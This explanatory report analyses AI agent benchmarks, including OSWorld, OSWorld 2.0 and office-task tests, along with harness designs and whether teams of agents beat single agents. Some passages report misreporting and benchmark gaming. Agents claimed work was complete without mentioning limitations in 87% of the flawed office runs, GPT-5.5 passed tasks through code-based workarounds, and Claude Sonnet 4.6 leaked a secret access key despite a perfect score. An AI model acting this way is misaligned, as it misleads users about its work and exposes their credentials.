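Self-conditioning may be one reason. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and found that agents kept repeating earlier mistakes in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based game about household chores. These are rough estimates, and an agent may also repeat a search because it can't generate a better one.

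Losing track of requirements is a different problem. A person who forgets part of a 272-word request can reread it, but an agent can do so only if the harness keeps the request in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

Web pages quickly fill a model's context window. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) reports that BrowserGym, a common harness for web tests, often gives the model more than 20,000 tokens at each step. If the harness kept everything, 50 steps would fill a million-token window. Some pages in a test of business software take up 500,000 tokens each, so two would fill it. The harness therefore has to discard most of what the agent has seen, usually before anyone knows which details will matter later.

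### Notes, summaries and checks

One remedy is to keep a record outside the conversation. *LongHorizon-Harness* splits a task into rounds. In each round, a manager reads the record and writes a "contract" for the next subtask, with its goal, its limits, the evidence so far and the conditions for accepting the result. An executor then does the work, starting from an empty context window. An auditor inspects the result with read-only tools, and the manager updates the record.

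A harness that combines notes, fresh contexts and audits raised the strict completion rate of Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus from 2.8% to 8.3% on the desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 20.0% to 34.3% on a subset of 34 tasks, or about five more tasks. These results don't show which parts of the harness helped, and both models still failed most tasks.

Shortening the history can also help. When Sinha and colleagues showed a model only its most recent turns, it kept an accurate running total for much longer because it saw fewer of its old mistakes. This works for a running total because the latest value contains everything the model needs. A web agent that remembered only its last few pages would forget what the user had asked for. Forgetting can greatly reduce performance, as GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved its earlier reasoning.

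A good summary would therefore leave out the details of failed attempts but keep the requirements, the facts, and a list of which approaches failed, since the agent might otherwise try them again. Magentic-One's ledger roughly follows this plan, but Fourney and colleagues did not test the ledger separately from the rest of the Orchestrator.

Memory across tasks works differently, by making tasks shorter. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) saves routines from earlier runs so that the agent doesn't have to rediscover them. If a saved routine cut a task from 60 steps to 30, an agent that got each step right 99% of the time would succeed 74% of the time instead of 55%. AWM scored 12 points higher than BrowserGym on WebArena, but the two ran on different versions of GPT-4, so memory may not account for the whole difference. Memory should help most on sites the agent uses repeatedly, like WebArena's,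 and least on a site it has never seen.

Self-checking, seemingly the obvious way to reach the 90% repair rate in the first table, had mixed results when Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total at every turn. Google's Gemma models improved at first, but their accuracy collapsed once the checks had used up their context windows. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking.

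An auditor that looks at the actual spreadsheet or shopping cart has better evidence than a model that rereads its own account of what it did. But an audit would have come too late for the Opus 4.6 runs that hit the step limit on Odysseys. Those runs needed a harness that tracked the remaining steps and made the agent start writing while it still had time.

### Length or content

The Odysseys results give a rough test of whether small errors explain the failures on hard tasks. Opus 4.6 completed 97.8% of the easy tasks, and almost no task took fewer than 15 steps. If each step had carried the same risk of failure on hard tasks, Opus would have completed at least 86% of them within the 100-step limit, but it completed 11%. So either the steps in hard tasks were riskier, or the tasks needed more steps than the limit allowed. The high share of unfinished runs suggests that the limit was a large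 part of the problem.

Opus's failures were also concentrated in certain tasks, as one would expect if some tasks were much harder for it than others. On hard tasks, it met 53% of the requirements on average. If it had met each one independently with that probability, it would have completed only about 2% of the tasks.

The content of a task therefore explains more of the failures than its length does. Long tasks tend to involve more items, more conditions to remember and more decisions about when to stop searching, and agents have trouble with all of these. Length itself matters mainly because longer tasks use up the step limit and the context window. Small errors that add up were a serious problem for models that answered without reasoning, and they probably still matter for tasks that need near-perfect reliability.

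This conclusion relies on benchmarks in which longer tasks also differ from shorter ones in other ways. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) takes the better approach of deliberately varying length and tracking how the mix of failures changes. On the web, a researcher could ask an agent to find one surgeon, then ten, then thirty, with the same conditions each time and enough steps to finish.

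## General computer use: short tasks and hours-long work

An agent that can operate a whole desktop can work outside the browser, for example to retouch a photograph, fill in a spreadsheet or copy a figure from an email into an accounting system. By early 2026, agents had passed the published human score on tasks that take a person a few minutes, but even the best agents fully complete fewer than half of the tasks that take a person an hour or more.

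### Screenshots, clicks and keys

People control most programs through the windows, menus and buttons on the screen, which make up a graphical user interface, or GUI. To use one, an agent's harness takes a screenshot and gives it to the model. The model replies with an action, such as clicking at a point 640 pixels across and 210 down, typing some text or pressing Enter. The harness carries out the action as if it came from a mouse or keyboard, pauses, and takes another screenshot. In XLANG Lab's tests for *OSWorld 2.0*, the pause lasted three seconds.

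Magentic-One's WebSurfer could click without knowing pixel positions because its harness could number the links and buttons on a web page. Many desktop programs and some websites don't provide a list of controls to number. Excel for the web, for example, draws much of its interface as a picture, so a harness can't read the cells from the page's code, and the model has to work out where to click from the image alone.

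Grounding, which means matching an intention to a place on the screen, can fail because the model aims a few pixels off and hits the neighbouring icon, or because the screen changes between the screenshot and the click. Typed text can also go to the wrong window, according to *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), by a team at Huawei.

Grounding, or finding items on the screen, was a serious weakness of some strong models in 2025. OpenAI's o3 completed 23.0% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a desktop benchmark, by itself and 51.0% when paired with Jedi, a small grounding model. Both figures are from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results.

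Other harnesses reduce the need for grounding. Some give the model the accessibility tree, a text description of the screen that operating systems provide for software used by blind people. Others let the model run code, so it can change a file without opening the program. The official results record which of these aids each agent had.

### How agents passed the human score on OSWorld

XLANG Lab released the first OSWorld benchmark in April 2024. It has 369 tasks in real programs, such as changing the line spacing in a document or resizing an image. A typical task takes a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. People completed 72.4% of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed 12.2%.

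XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent two months fixing some 300 problems with the tasks. Websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors, and some checks rejected correct work. For example, one task was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. An agent could reasonably double-space the empty line between them or leave it alone, but the original check accepted only one of these.

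When the repaired version came out in July 2025, the best agent scored about 61%. In December, an agent from Simular reached 72.6% by making ten attempts at each task and choosing among them. In February 2026, Lenovo's HIPPO Agent passed the human score with a single attempt per task, scoring 74.5%.

By August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% from screenshots alone, and Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a full system that could also run code, had scored 90.2%. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 86.2% for another model that used only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. In November, the Huawei team reached 93.5% with a harness built around Claude Opus 5.

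The human score comes from the tasks as they were before the repairs. Some of the people's failures may have been due to faults that XLANG Lab later fixed, so on the repaired version people would probably score higher and the agents' lead of 14 to 21 points would be somewhat smaller. The human score would have to improve a lot to erase that lead.

### Office tasks in a browser

A newer test gives similar results for everyday office software. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent receives a short brief and some files, and works only from screenshots. A program then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

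Three models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored 98%. Most of the points they lost were on two tasks that involve following a drawn line, and Opus 5.5 scored 100% on the other 50 tasks. Artificial Analysis tried several ways of making the tasks harder but found none that was fair and also separated the best models.

Five of the models lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. At least when the screen stays still, this counts against Steelman Labs' view that agents fail mainly because they can't operate an interface. Misread screens caused most of the losses, accounting for 48% to 100% of the lost points in the seven models the company audited. Kelly and colleagues found a similar weakness with still pictures.

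The agents rarely noticed these errors. They finished but lost points in 400 attempts, and in 349 of these (87%) they reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Their instructions were to finish once they believed the work was complete. An agent that misreads a 3 as an 8 has no sign that its total is wrong, so its report will sound as confident as a correct one.

Running the task again only partly helps. For four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the losses came from items they got wrong in every attempt, so two runs that agree may share the same mistake.

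Artificial Analysis gives no human score for these tasks. The 98% is also a partial-credit score, so it does not mean agents completed 98% of the tasks perfectly. Even so, the best agents make very few mistakes on these ordinary office jobs when the brief is clear and nothing changes along the way.

### Work that takes hours

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 to test agents on whole pieces of work. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as those in the first version. The agent uses desktop programs and 31 websites built for the benchmark, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. In some tasks, a message that changes the requirements arrives while the agent is working. In others, the agent must ask the user for missing information. A language model plays the user, working from a fixed set of facts.

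At the end, the grading software checks the files and websites against an average of 27 conditions. Strict completion requires all of these conditions to be met. Language models make some of the judgements, such as whether an email suits its context, but these account for 11.5% of the total score.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results, with 20.6% strict completion and a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 had 13.0% and 49.5%. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or about $350 per fully completed task. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per attempt, or about $200 per fully completed task.

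OSWorld 2.0 has no human success rate. Two annotators completed every task during the quality checks, and the team removed any that remained impossible or ambiguous. People can therefore do the work, but it is unknown how often a person would pass all 27 checks on the first attempt. The human times are estimates. Each annotator chose a range, such as two to five hours, and the team combined the midpoints.

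The table shows strict completion by estimated human time for three of the models.

| Human time | Number of tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| Over 163 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

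A fourth model, MiniMax M3, also completed none of the longest tasks. The analysis did not include Opus 4.8. Each zero alone is weak evidence, since a model that completes 13% of all tasks would fail 17 in a row about 9% of the time by chance. The decline across the whole table is stronger evidence.

Length can't be the only problem, because the agents also failed at least three-quarters of the shortest tasks. XLANG Lab compared the annotators' time estimates with the average partial score of five models. Among tasks that should take a person less than half an hour, 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. These percentages are only a rough guide, because they appear to describe nine tasks and the average includes two weak models. But they fit Fithian's finding, on METR's mostly technical tasks, that how long a short task takes people is a poor predictor of its difficulty.

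The agents spent much of their effort finding things on the screen, working out how tools behave and extracting information. They spent about 10% of it on verification. Every model spent less than 7% on recovering from mistakes and repairing them combined, and Opus 4.7 spent about 5%.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

One long task shows how an agent can come close to success and still fail. The user spoke at Stanford and attended NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and wants the agent to claim the travel costs through the university's expense system.

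The agent starts with the travel policy, which gives an account code for each type of expense. It then searches the inbox for the conference registration, flight tickets and hotel receipts. One receipt lists four nights at $461.50, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38, and the agent must enter the total of $2,353.99. The policy also requires the agent to match each charge to the bank records.

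The form requires an employee number and a cost centre, neither of which is in the request or the emails. The agent has to realise that an earlier expense report will contain them. In the run that XLANG Lab describes, the agent took 493 steps to find them there, write a short program to assemble three evidence documents, fill in five expense lines, choose an approver and submit the claim.

The claim received a partial score of 0.76 because the agent entered a wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. Under strict scoring this counts as a failure. A real finance office might send the claim back for correction, so the partial score better reflects how much work the agent saved. But the agent submitted the claim without noticing the errors, and the user would have had to check every line to find them.

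### A close button that moves

In another task, which involves far less paperwork, the agent has to find the Paris hotel Le Meurice on a travel site and select a Deluxe Suite. It first has to close an advertisement that drifts around the screen.

A person follows the advertisement with the mouse and clicks the cross. The agent sees a still image, thinks, and clicks where the cross used to be. If the advertisement moves at *v* pixels per second, the agent clicks *t* seconds after the screenshot, and the cross is *w* pixels wide, a click aimed at its centre will miss whenever

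*v* × *t* > *w* / 2

If the cross moves at 50 pixels per second, it travels 250 pixels during a five-second delay. If it is 30 pixels wide, the agent would have to click within 0.3 seconds to hit it. A model that thinks longer misses by more, and a single screenshot doesn't show the speed or direction it would need to aim ahead.

GPT-5.5 earned full marks here by going through the website's code instead of the page, a method Steelman Labs criticised. In another task, it passed a browser game by inserting a program that read the screen and pressed the keys. It completed three of the six tasks with a constantly changing screen, far above its overall rate of 13%. Because of these workarounds, the scores are weak evidence of whether it can react in time.

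An agent can also get full marks while doing damage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a perfect official score on a programming task, but the code it uploaded contained a secret access key. The model had seen the key in the file but treated it only as part of how the program ran. A separate safety check caught the leak.

Grading errors also lower some scores. In a visa application, Opus 4.7 found that a bank certificate showed $12,000 when the applicant needed $18,000. It stopped, asked the user for a new certificate, checked it and submitted the form, but lost some points because of a fault in the grading.

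### Scores since the launch

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen quickly, but they are hard to compare. XLANG Lab's original tests used the June release, and an August release changed some tasks and their grading. Some companies run only the offline subset, and others use their own harnesses. Steel.dev notes these conditions for each entry on its leaderboard. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, publishes its own leaderboard.

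| Agent | Strict | Partial | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release, run by XLANG Lab |
| Claude Opus 5, Snorkel's lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% | Release not stated |
| Claude Opus 5, Snorkel's higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | Release not stated |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | August release, in Meta's own harness |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release, with tasks and grading modified by Anthropic |
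| GPT-6 Astra | no figure | 72.6% | August release, offline subset, run by OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | no figure | 70.5% | August release, offline subset, derived from OpenAI's statement |
| Gemini 4 Argon | no figure | 69.2% | August release, offline subset, best of three runs by Google |

The two Snorkel entries for Opus 5 have the same effort setting but differ by 13 points in strict completion. The percentages are consistent with 33 of 105 tasks and 43 of 97, so each run may have left out some of the 108 tasks. Counting the missing tasks as failures would lower the higher score to about 40%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 also has two results, 32.0% in Meta's run and 39.3% on Snorkel's leaderboard.

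A ten-point difference between rows therefore does not show which model is better. A safer conclusion is that strict completion has roughly doubled since June, to around 40%. Steel.dev lists no scores for the November models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why 78% of the checks gives only 42% of the tasks

Epoch AI charts strict completion on OSWorld 2.0, while Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score, so the same agent can look mediocre on Epoch AI's site and close to finishing its tasks on Steel.dev's. A large gap between the two scores means that the agent completes parts of many tasks without finishing them.

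Suppose an agent had a 78% chance of passing each check, and the checks were independent of each other. Its chance of passing all 27 would be

0.78²⁷ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.1%. Fable 5.1's strict completion was 41.7%, more than 300 times as high. Its failures must therefore cluster in particular tasks. It passes everything in some tasks and misses many checks in others.

The two scores also show how well it did on the tasks it failed to complete. If completed tasks count for 100%, the average for the rest is

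(77.9 − 41.7) / (100 − 41.7) ≈ 62%

or about 17 of 27 checks. This is approximate, because some checks carry more weight than others. The same calculation gives 43% for Opus 4.8 at launch.

The pattern of failures suggests larger causes that affect many checks at once. If failures were instead unrelated slips spread evenly over all the checks, an agent would have to pass about 97% of them to complete 42% of the tasks, which doesn't match the actual pattern. An agent that overlooks a new purchasing rule, for instance, will get every order under that rule wrong, and one that can't interpret an engineering drawing will fail most of the checks on the part it models. Reducing small random errors would do little for such tasks, as with the long web tasks in the previous section.

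### Other tests of professional work

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks 305 long tasks into 2,814 subgoals to find out where agents go wrong. An agent usually has to finish one subgoal before it can start the next. The tasks involve an average of 3.45 programs, compared with 1.34 in the first OSWorld, and some run on unusual versions of Linux.

Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, and between 31% and 44% on OSWorld 2.0, measured by strict completion. Using several programs in a fixed order therefore seems to be a smaller obstacle than the hidden information and changing instructions that OSWorld 2.0 adds. This comparison is only suggestive, because the benchmarks also differ in how their tasks are chosen and graded.

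A language model grades the OSWorld-Pro runs. On whether an agent had completed a subgoal, the best grader agreed with human labels 94.1% of the time, almost as often as a second person did (95.6%). The grader was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals. The analysis found that some models often missed their targets when clicking. Opus 5 sometimes completed every subgoal but also spent more than 50 steps on unrelated actions, which a pass-or-fail score would not show.

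Agents' Last Exam covers a broader range of work. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, it has more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional fields, and graders compare the agent's files with hidden reference answers. Agents can use programs on screen, type commands or write code. Only 34% of the public tasks list graphical software as the main tool, so the benchmark tests general professional work more than the ability to operate a graphical interface.

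Snorkel's page lists GPT-6.2 Astra first on version 1.1 of this exam with 47.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 46.9% and Qwen 4 with 46.7%. These scores are too close for the order to mean much, and the symbols beside the second and third entries may indicate different test conditions.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) makes the most direct comparison with paid work. It gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

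This test compares an agent's work with a professional's finished work. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% means that it matched or beat the professional on about two projects in five. Scores rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months.

### Clicking or writing code

Agents can often edit a file with a program instead of using the screen. When Artificial Analysis repeated its office tasks without a browser and let the models run code on the files, the best models scored two to three points higher. The cost per attempt fell from $0.17 to $0.087 with GPT-6.1 Terra and from $2.90 to $0.94 with Claude Opus 5.5.

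The savings were larger on 25 longer banking tasks, where code cut costs by about 80% for Terra and 90% for GPT-6 Luna. A few lines of code can fill in a whole column, while an agent using the screen may need many clicks and screenshots. Code also reads numbers directly from the file, so the agent can't misread them on the screen.

On OSWorld 2.0, the choice made less difference to success. GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code, files or hidden website functions in 77 of the 108 tasks and Opus 4.7 in only 15, but they fully completed 14 and 15 tasks respectively. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per task, compared with $36 for Opus 4.7, though the saving may come from other differences between the models rather than from using code.

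Code works badly when a person needs to be able to edit the result. One task required an animated slide in the style of a video tutorial. GPT-5.5 recognised the effects, but it produced a series of finished images instead of the movable objects the user needed. The slide might have looked right, but nobody could have edited it in the usual way.

MiniMax M3 had the most trouble settling on an approach. Searching, retrying and changing strategy dominated 46 of its 108 runs, and it scored zero on 45% of all its runs. Weak models may waver because they are failing, so these figures do not prove that wavering causes failure.

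The sensible policy is to let the agent use both code and the screen. Huawei's harness includes instructions for the model to use code when the result is in a file, and the screen when the result must be in an open program.

### Better models or better harnesses

OSWorld-Verified makes it possible to compare both kinds of improvement. Anthropic's models gained 50 points on it without code or an elaborate harness. Using only screenshots and at most 100 steps, they scored 35.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 62.9% (Sonnet 4.5), 72.1% (Sonnet 4.6) and 86.0% (Fable 5).

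The next table compares the same model with and without a stronger harness. The last column shows how many of the original failures the harness removed.

| Model | By itself | In a stronger harness | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 23.0% | 51.0% (Jedi) | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 81.5% (Pointer Agent) | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 93.5% (Huawei) | 61% |

Harnesses added 28 percentage points to the oldest model's score and about ten to the newer ones', as the Big Model camp would predict. But a model at 83% can gain only 17 more points, and the newest harness removed the largest share of failures. Because the three harnesses differ, the comparison can't establish a trend, but it doesn't suggest that harnesses have stopped mattering.

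Huawei's harness addresses several problems that appeared in Magentic-One's logs. Before the first action, it checks which programs and files exist and whether the task is possible. It keeps only the three latest screenshots and repeats the key facts before every decision. It also counts failed actions itself and eventually blocks any that keep failing in the same way, whereas Magentic-One's stall counter depended on the Orchestrator detecting the repetition.

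After each action, the harness reports whether it worked and supplies a new screenshot of the window. The agent can also read a saved file from disk, so it doesn't have to judge the result from the screen. None of these checks during the task requires an extra call to a language model.

The ten-point gain has two other possible sources. Huawei's agent could run code, while Anthropic's own entry could not. The team also wrote most of its general working rules in response to failures it had seen. If those failures came from OSWorld's public tasks, some of the rules may suit the benchmark better than ordinary work.

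The evidence on longer tasks is thinner. Letting Opus 4.7 take several actions per step raised its strict completion on OSWorld 2.0 from 13.9% to 18.2%. The harness in *LongHorizon-Harness* gives its agent a command line that the official baselines generally lacked, so a comparison with them can't separate the effect of its notes and checks from the effect of the command line. Allowing more steps helps some models much more than others. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Opus 4.7's partial score rose from 20.3% with 150 steps to 49.1% with 500, while the score of GPT-5.5, which takes several actions per step, rose only from 46.7% to 49.5%.

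Newer models have raised scores by at least as much. With several actions per step, strict completion rose from 20.6% for Opus 4.8 to at least 31.4% for Opus 5, although the two runs may have used different releases of the tasks. Testing Opus 5 or a later model in Huawei's harness on OSWorld 2.0 would show whether the same checks also help when the instructions change halfway through.

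## Whether several agents do better than one

Removing any worker from Magentic-One lowered its score, but Fourney and colleagues did not compare the team with a single agent that had the same model and tools. Other researchers later compared teams with single agents on equal budgets. Teams did much better on some tasks with separate parts, and much worse when each step depended on the one before.

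### The case for a team

A research task can overfill a model's context window. Suppose a user wants five facts about each of 30 companies, and each company requires reading two web pages of 20,000 tokens each. A single agent would have to read 1.2 million tokens. If ten agents took three companies each, each agent would read 120,000 tokens and send the lead agent a short table. They could also work at the same time and finish much sooner.

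Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a team of this kind. A lead agent plans the research and assigns parts of it to subagents, which search in parallel and report back. On Anthropic's own research test, the team scored 90.2% higher than a single agent. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

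The 90.2% is a relative gain. It would fit a rise from 20% to 38% as well as one from 45% to 86%.

Teams have two other possible advantages. Each agent can have a model and tools suited to its job, as Magentic-One's workers did. An agent that starts with an empty context can also check another's work without taking on its assumptions. This matters because Sinha and colleagues found that some models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones.

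Magentic-One's Orchestrator chooses one worker at a time, so its agents cannot save time by searching in parallel. The case for using several agents therefore depends on their separate contexts, their specialised tools and the Orchestrator's checks.

### The case against

Cognition published the opposing argument in the same month, in "Don't Build Multi-Agents", an essay by its co-founder Walden Yan. The essay's first principle, according to the summary *Cognition / Devin*, is to share full records of what agents have done, not just individual messages. An agent that receives only a short description of its subtask doesn't know what the others have decided, or why.

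Yan's example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between pipes. One agent builds the background but makes it look like Super Mario, and another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Each agent made reasonable choices where its instructions left room, but the choices conflict, and a third agent has to combine the results. In an interview in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan argued that a single agent with well-managed context can often do better.

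Another objection to using several agents is the cost of the extra tokens. Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool* quotes Anthropic's figures that agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams about 15 times as many. By these figures, a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, although the tasks behind the two averages may differ.

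The two companies disagreed less than the essay's title suggests. Anthropic also considered teams a poor fit for work where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other. It gave most coding as an example, and Cognition was writing mainly about coding.

Cognition has since started using teams of agents for some jobs. According to its April 2026 account, summarised in ZenML's *Multi agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*, a review agent finds an average of two bugs in each pull request, 58% of them severe, and teams under a manager agent handle week-long projects. Cognition still has trouble training models to delegate and communicate well.

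According to the blog gu-log, Cognition's new designs all let only one agent make changes, while the others contribute information or advice. This avoids the Flappy Bird problem, because a single agent makes all the choices that end up in the product. The bug figures come from a company that sells the reviewer, and they don't show how many bugs a second check by the original agent would have found.

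### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025) developed MAST, a widely used classification of team failures, by labelling the logs of several multi-agent systems. It has 14 types of failure in three groups: specification, misalignment between agents, and verification. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) give the agreement between MAST labellers as 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

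Specification failures include disobeying the task's instructions and repeating steps. Misalignment failures include ignoring another agent's information and failing to ask for clarification. Verification failures include accepting an answer that no agent has properly checked.

The two most common problems in Magentic-One's logs were repeated actions and unverified answers, which belong to the specification and verification groups. Single agents have both problems too, so a multi-agent system's failures don't necessarily come from how its agents work together. Replacing Magentic-One with a single agent would not necessarily have fixed either problem.

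The mix of failures also depends on how much the agents share. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied systems with a common orchestrator and workspace. When each agent keeps a private context, new problems appear, such as an agent never discovering that another has an ability it needs.

### Finding the agent at fault

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could diagnose failures in multi-agent systems. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems, including Magentic-One, on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench. For each failure log, three experts identified the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success.

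This was hard even for people. The experts spent about 84 hours on it in total. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels at first and settled those by discussion. To judge whether a browsing agent had missed something, they sometimes had to visit the same websites.

The researchers then tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the mistake in a log. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table shows its accuracy on the Magentic-One logs when the researchers also gave it the correct answer to the original question.

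| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| One step at a time | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Repeated halving | 51.7% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% |

Reading the whole log worked best for identifying the agent, but it was barely better than guessing for identifying the step. Using this method to pick the agent and then checking only that agent's steps one by one raised step accuracy to 12.3%. OpenAI's o1 reached 13.8% by reading one step at a time. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, GPT-4o's step accuracy fell to almost zero with all three methods.

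This helps explain why Magentic-One's recovery process was weak, since its Orchestrator had to diagnose each stall with GPT-4o or o1-preview. These results come from models of 2024 and early 2025, and newer models are probably better at diagnosing stalls.

WebSurfer made the decisive error more often than any other agent. A single agent would have had to do the same browsing, so many of these failures probably reflect weak browsing more than poor teamwork. But blaming one agent can hide the cause if that agent acted on bad information. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes outdated search results leading to a plausible but wrong plan, which a worker then carries out faithfully. It also advises developers to rule out a broken test or environment before they blame any agent.

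### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

A team of agents that uses four times as many tokens as a single agent may do better just because of the extra tokens. Kim and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by giving teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and computing budget. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, though one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks.

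The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the simplest, agents worked independently and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the others, agents debated as equals, worked under an orchestrator, or did both. The table shows average success rates. The design in the middle column is closest to Magentic-One's.

| Benchmark | One agent | Team with an orchestrator | Best kind of team |
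|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |

Teams of agents gained most over a single agent on financial analysis. One agent could study news about regulation, another a company's official filings and a third the effect on its operations, before the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent researched these topics one after another and covered less.

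Teams fell furthest behind a single agent on PlanCraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. The first two agents were unnecessary, because the recipe took an instant to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. Sending messages to each other used up effort that the agents needed for the task.

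The relative change averaged −0.3% across all the benchmarks and kinds of team, but it ranged from −70.0% to +80.8%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

The budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues say in one place that they matched iterations and in another that they matched tokens, but they also report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as single agents. If the teams did have more tokens, the results where they lost are more convincing, and the results where they won are less so. The software and command-line results also come from only 20 tasks each.

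### When the single agent is already good

Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. A strong agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, while coordination still adds overhead. This supports the Big Model camp's prediction that teams will matter less as models improve.

The threshold is only approximate. The best kind of team gained 3.5 points on WorkBench, which was above the threshold, and the orchestrated team lost 6.6 points on Terminal-Bench, which was below it. The statistical model behind the threshold explained about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it. It was better at identifying the best design, which it did in 87% of new cases, compared with 20% by chance.

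The study varied how agents communicated but did not test the value of giving each agent different tools, which is part of Magentic-One's rationale. A team whose browsing agent has a better browsing model might gain where these teams did not.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect single agents to win. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that a team writes from that context. Then

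I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. An ideal agent with all the material will therefore do at least as well as one that reads only the messages.

Real models don't use their context perfectly. If a model overlooks a fact buried in 500 pages, a good summary may help it more than the full text. Tran and Kiela accept this and predict teams can catch up when long or cluttered contexts confuse a single agent. The formula also assumes the messages come from material the single agent already has. In web research, a team may find pages that a single agent would not have room to read.

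The experiment compared a single agent with five kinds of team, across four models, on questions that require combining several facts. Each system had a limit on the number of tokens it could use for reasoning. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, some teams did better than the single agent. With 500, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team 38.0%. At every limit above the smallest, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with it.

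Tran and Kiela also found that Gemini did not reliably use its reasoning budget, so the comparison is less exact for Google's models. The results are good evidence against splitting a chain of reasoning among agents, but weaker evidence about splitting a search, because the questions required no browsing.

### BrowseComp and the price of extra tokens

BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure information on the web. OpenAI wrote its 1,266 questions so that the answers are short and easy to check but hard to find. A question in this style might ask for a footballer who played for two particular clubs, was born in a certain decade and later opened a bakery. Checking one player takes minutes, but finding the right one might mean searching through hundreds.

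Teams still help on this test, even with models that do very well alone.

| Model | One agent | Team | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
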